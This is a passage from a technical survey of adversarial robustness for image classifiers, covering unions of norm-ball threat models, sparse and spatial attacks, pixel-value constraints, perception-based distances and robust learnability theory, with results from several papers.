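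The bound limits certificates that use only the label's probability under noise whose distribution is the same for every input. It does not rule out ℓ∞-robust networks, or proofs of robustness that use the network's weights or other information about its outputs. A network may also still be accurate under heavy noise, for example if it removes the noise before classifying the image. Higher resolution can make that easier. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d and doubles the noise the certificate needs, but averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves independent noise again.

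## Perturbation sets that are not convex or not symmetric

Most of the theory so far assumes one convex, symmetric set B that is the same at every input. Many plausible adversaries break at least one of these conditions, for example by choosing between several norms, changing a few pixels completely, or rotating the whole picture. The earlier matching formula for the lowest robust error on a finite sample does not require any of these conditions. It depends only on which neighbourhoods overlap, so it holds for every threat model below. Results that use the dual norm often still hold for linear classifiers but fail for others.

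### Unions of norm balls

Suppose that for each input the adversary may pick a perturbation from any one of the sets ε₁B₁, …, ε_mB_m. Their union is usually not convex, but by the convex-hull lemma this makes no difference to a linear classifier. The dual norm of the hull is the same maximum that a defender facing an unknown attack can penalise,

$$\max_i\ \varepsilon_i\|w\|_{B_i*},$$

and the formulas for the robust margin, the worst-case loss and the Rademacher complexity all hold with this norm in place of the old one.

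The theorem on two Gaussian classes holds only in part. It still gives the best linear classifier, with z\* the closest point of the hull to μ. However, the lower bound for other classifiers can use only shifts that the adversary can make. The adversary can move one class by a vector u from one ball and the other class by a vector v from another, so the bound applies to the midpoint (u + v)/2 but not to every point of the hull.

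For example, suppose Σ = I and μ has one entry of 2 and a hundred entries of 0.2. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 0.2 can erase all the weak features, and the lowest robust error is 0.036. An ℓ1 adversary with budget 2 can erase the strong feature, and the lowest robust error is 0.023. If the adversary can choose between the two, the robust error of the best linear classifier rises to 0.090. No classifier gets below 0.089, so a nonlinear one could do only slightly better.

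In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh describe data on which a classifier cannot be robust to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. The first feature equals the label y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is Gaussian with mean yη and variance 1, where η is of order 1/√d. The perturbation budget is 2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1. They prove that the average of any classifier's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robust errors is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

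The result follows from two attacks that produce the same distribution of inputs. The ℓ∞ adversary can subtract 2η from every weak feature of an input labelled +1, and the ℓ1 adversary can flip the sign of the first feature of an input labelled −1. Any answer on the resulting inputs is therefore wrong for one of the two labels. The same holds with the labels exchanged, and adding up the errors gives the bound. Tramèr and Boneh also find cases in which some nonlinear classifier withstands the union but no linear classifier does, and no classifier withstands an adversary who can blend the two kinds of perturbation.

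### Training networks against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training of neural networks in two ways, training on either the most damaging example found in any of the balls or one example from each ball. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), a network trained only against ℓ∞ reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞, and one trained only against ℓ1 reached 66.2% under ℓ1. A single network that matched both could reach at most 66.2% against the union. Training on the most damaging example reached 61.1%, and training on one example from each ball reached 59.4%. Both networks had 100% accuracy in training, so they fell short only on new images.

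Letting the adversary blend ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations lowered the first network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A drop this small suggests that the network behaves almost linearly near the data.

The largest loss over a union of sets is the largest of the maxima over the individual sets, so training on the worst example would be exact if the search within each set were exact. In practice these searches are imperfect, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) proposes a better one, multi steepest descent. At every step it tries a move suited to each norm, projects each result onto the matching ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. A strict ℓ1 step would change only one coordinate, which is too slow, so both papers spread the step over several. The table gives accuracies for a small residual network on CIFAR-10,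 with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
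| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The ℓ1-trained network does badly even under ℓ1 because it resists only attacks that follow the gradient. Tramèr and Boneh explain a similar failure on MNIST. Their ℓ∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack cannot raise them above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack could, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so attacks that follow the gradient fail where gradient-free attacks succeed. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding, so gradient attacks made them look more robust than they were. With gradient-free attacks included, Maini and colleagues measured 58.4% union accuracy on MNIST for training with multi steepest descent and 42.1% for training on the worst of the three attacks.

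Later methods add to this framework. *RAMP* (2024) trains a network to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, instead train one ℓ1-robust and one ℓ∞-robust network, connect them by a curve in the space of weights, and use networks along the curve as "experts". A router inside the final model sends each input to one expert in each of three layers.

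| Data and method | Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar outputs | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| The same with the correlation penalty | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, similar outputs | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| The same with the correlation penalty | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
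| CIFAR-100, routed experts | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet-100, routed experts | 4/255, 2, 75 | 42.0% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 39.7% |

In every row, the union accuracy is close to the lowest accuracy for a single norm, because nearly every image that fails under an easier attack also fails under the hardest one. A union score therefore depends mostly on the harshest budget, and scores at different budgets are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 attack gives the lowest accuracy at the smaller budgets and the ℓ2 attack gives the lowest at the larger ones.

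With five expert layers instead of three, the union accuracy of Zhang and Wang's model rises to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the better of their two comparison methods. They also designed an ℓ∞ attack on the router that pushes inputs towards the ℓ1 expert and fools that expert at the same time. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. If these figures describe the whole three-layer model at the usual budget, its union accuracy is lower than the standard attacks indicated, and it has no advantage over the better comparison method on CIFAR-100.

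Papers also use the word "union" to mean different things. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, which can be far higher than the share of images a network classifies correctly under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network has an average accuracy of 44.9% under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but it classifies only 16.4% of images correctly under both.

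### Sparse attacks

A sparse attack may change at most k coordinates. Without a limit on the size of each change, the perturbation set is unbounded. Its convex hull is the whole space, because any vector δ is the average of the d vectors dδᵢeᵢ, each of which changes at most one coordinate. Changing a single coordinate can then reverse the prediction of any linear classifier that gives that coordinate a non-zero weight.

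Now cap each change at 1. If the adversary alters the coordinates in a set T of size at most k, then

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_{i\in T}w_i\delta_i\ \le\ \sum_{i\in T}|w_i|\ \le\ \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest } |w_i|.$$

Setting δᵢ = sign(wᵢ) on the k coordinates with the largest |wᵢ| reaches this value. The same value is the dual norm of w for the intersection of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 and the ℓ1 ball of radius k. That intersection is therefore the convex hull of the sparse set, and a linear classifier has the same robust error against both. With w = (4, 3, 2, 1) and k = 2, the sparse adversary can lower the score by 7. An ℓ1 adversary with budget 2 can lower it by 8, and an ℓ∞ adversary with budget 1 can lower it by 10.

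For networks, only the inclusion of the sparse perturbations in the ℓ1 ball still applies. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, replacing k of them changes the image by at most k in the ℓ1 norm, so a network that withstands the ℓ1 ball of radius k also withstands the sparse attack. Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1 for this reason. A network robust at their budget of 12 would withstand arbitrary changes to any twelve pixel values, or four complete RGB pixels.

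Defending against the convex hull of a set of sparse perturbations can lead to a higher robust error than necessary, because nonlinear classifiers can exploit the sparsity. For example, suppose there are 100 features with Σ = I and a mean of 0.2 each, and the adversary can change one feature by up to 10. The hull is the ℓ1 ball of radius 10, and by the Gaussian theorem the best linear classifier has a robust error of 0.159. That classifier sums the features, so changing one of them can lower a typical score of 20 by 10. A classifier that first clips every feature to the range from −2 to 2 has an average score of about 19 and can lose at most 4, so its robust error is at most about 0.058. No such improvement is possible against the full ℓ1 ball.

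### The limits on pixel values

Keeping x + δ inside the box [0, 1]^d of valid pixel values leaves the adversary only part of εB. This part is convex, but it is usually not symmetric and it changes with the input. To raise a linear score w·x, the adversary has room γᵢ in coordinate i, where γᵢ is 1 − xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. Under ℓ∞ the largest increase is

$$\sum_i|w_i|\min(\varepsilon,\gamma_i).$$

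The usual term ε‖w‖₁ is now an upper bound. In an image with only pure black and white pixels, every coordinate can move in just one direction. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the adversary can use about half of the weights, so the bound is about twice the true value.

For ℓp with 1 < p < ∞, the best perturbation is

$$\delta_i=\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\min\Big(\gamma_i,\ \big(|w_i|/c\big)^{1/(p-1)}\Big),$$

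with c chosen so that the perturbation uses the whole budget, if there is room. Duhme and colleagues build their attacks for p above 1 from steps of this form, which take time of order d log d to compute. The simpler method of ignoring the box and clipping afterwards is exact for a linear score under ℓ∞, since the coordinates do not share a budget. Under other norms it wastes budget. Suppose w = (3, 4), x = (0.2, 0.9) and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Without the box, the best perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the score by 2.5. Clipping it gives (0.3, 0.1) and an increase of 1.3. The best perturbation inside the box is about (0.49, 0.1), with an increase of 1.87.

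In a sparse attack that may replace k values, the adversary picks those with the k largest products |wᵢ|γᵢ. Under all these attacks, the worst-case loss is still convex in w because it is a maximum of convex functions, but no single norm of w describes it. The pairing argument still holds because the midpoint of two images is also an image.

### Rotations and shifts

A small rotation or shift leaves a picture looking almost the same but can change many pixels a lot. For example, moving a sharp white line by its own width turns white pixels black. The set of rotated and shifted pictures is also far from convex, since the average of two rotated pictures shows two overlapping copies of the image. The one advantage for the defender is that these attacks have few parameters, so a tester can try a fine grid of angles and positions on every image. For a linear classifier, the worst case is the lowest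 score on that grid.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a conflict between ℓ∞ and spatial robustness in a variant of their earlier model. The spatial adversary can move the strong feature to any of N positions, for example N = 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier that ignores all those positions resists the spatial adversary but relies on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ adversary controls. The average of the two robust errors is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

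Blending ℓp attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier, because halving the size of an ℓp ball halves the damage it does to the score. But halving the number of available positions need not halve the damage from moving a feature, so a half-strength shift plus half-strength noise can do more damage than either attack at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this happens in their model for linear classifiers that give the strong feature the largest weight. They then trained networks on the worse of an ℓ∞ attack and a spatial attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. On MNIST, accuracy was 83.8% against the union of the two attacks and 62.6% against blends. On CIFAR-10, it was 65.7% and 56.0%, a drop about three times as large as for blends of ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

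### Distance and human perception

Rotations are one sign that ℓp distance fits human perception poorly. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a rose hip. Adding noise, blurring the picture and changing its colour saturation each produce an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255, nearly the largest possible, and the fruit remains recognisable. Another perturbation of the same size turns the picture into an image of a different class. Any ℓ∞ ball around the photograph that includes the harmless changes therefore also includes the harmful one.

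Researchers have tried to replace ℓp norms with learned distances. DreamSim, for example, compares images by their internal representations in neural networks and is fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. But Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all such distances are vulnerable to adversarial examples, because they are computed by networks. The set of images within a given learned distance of an original image is also not convex, so an attack can project onto it only approximately and with a lot of computation.

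Norm balls are usually defended as a minimal test. The argument is that a change too small for a person to notice should not alter a classifier's answer, and that a network that fails this test is not robust in any wider sense. This is convincing when the budget is too small to change any true label. At larger budgets, the true label may change within the ball, so a classifier can fail the test by answering correctly.

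Robustness to ℓp attacks also guarantees little against other perturbations. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network of Tramèr and Boneh withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 71.0% of images, but only 8.7% when the adversary can choose between an ℓ∞ attack and a rotation or shift. In a study of 21 attacks, however, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training against an ℓp attack improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, while training against most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. Training started from a network already robust to ℓ∞ attacks, so it had ℓp robustness to lose.

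### Projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a threat model, projected displacement, that depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. For an input x, they take stored training images x̃ from the other classes, and call the unit vector u from x towards each x̃ an unsafe direction. The threat of a perturbation δ is

$$\max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{g(u)},\qquad g(u)=\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2.$$

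The allowed set at threshold ε contains every δ with δ·u ≤ εg(u) for every unsafe direction u. It is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, and standard attacks can project onto it exactly. It is not symmetric, because moving away from another class carries no threat. The set also differs from one input to the next.

Because of the factor ½, δ has a threat below 1 exactly when x + δ is closer to x, in Euclidean distance, than to any stored image of another class. Expanding the squared distances shows this. So if x is a stored image, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored image labels every such perturbation of x correctly. The method still relies on Euclidean distance between images, but it compares these distances with one another instead of setting a fixed limit on them.

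The allowed set can be unbounded. On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues store 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, which gives about 50,000 unsafe directions in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. Any perturbation at right angles to all of these directions has zero threat, however large it is, and only the limits on pixel values restrict its size. For a linear classifier and an input labelled +1, the adversary can lower the score without limit unless −w is a combination of unsafe directions with non-negative coefficients. The earlier formula for asymmetric sets in the Gaussian model does not apply here because it assumes the same set at every input.

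An idealised version replaces the stored images with the true boundary between labels. The correct classifier is then robust at every input at threshold 1, so accuracy and robustness never conflict. The definition of Suggala and colleagues has the same property, and both definitions require knowing the true labels away from the data.

To test the practical version, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their average threats with those of unsafe perturbations. No ℓ∞ threshold separated the two groups. With projected displacement and with DreamSim, some thresholds exclude the unsafe perturbations and include most of the corruptions. Each unsafe perturbation in this test replaces one picture with a picture from another class. A subtler change, such as painting out the one object that determines the label, would be a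 harder test.

### Learning with arbitrary sets

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, allow arbitrary neighbourhoods N(x). They prove that if a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, some learner can get as close as desired to the lowest robust error in the class, given enough examples. The learner fits many classifiers to parts of the sample and combines them by majority vote. The combined classifier may not belong to the class, and for some classes and neighbourhoods, every learner that must choose a classifier from the class fails.

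A construction similar to their proof shows how this can happen. Take 3m inputs, all labelled +1, with non-overlapping neighbourhoods. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that predicts −1 at a single point in each of the m chosen neighbourhoods and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a −1 point, so the VC dimension is at most 1. Pick one classifier at random and draw data only from the 2m inputs whose neighbourhoods contain none of its −1 points. After m examples, a learner restricted to the class must still choose a classifier that predicts −1 somewhere in m neighbourhoods, and it cannot tell which unseen inputs can be drawn. Its robust error averages at least 1/4, however large m is. The classifier that always predicts +1 has zero robust error, but it is not in the class.

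Linear classifiers avoid this problem whenever the perturbation set is bounded and the same at every input, even if it is neither convex nor symmetric. The worst attack only changes the offset b of the classifier sign(w·x + b). The offset becomes b − εh(−w) for inputs labelled +1 and b + εh(w) for inputs labelled −1, where h is the support function of the set. The d weights and two offsets determine all the errors, so the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most d + 2. So a learner can pick the linear classifier with the lowest robust error on the sample, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d.

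The general guarantee, from Montasser and colleagues, is much weaker than the one for two Gaussian classes and a convex symmetric B. Its bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and it compares the learner only with the best classifier in the class. In the Gaussian case, the plug-in estimator of Dan and colleagues has an excess error of order d/n relative to the best classifier of any kind. The same conclusion does not hold for sparse attacks, because in the clipping example the best linear classifier can have nearly three times the robust error of a nonlinear one.
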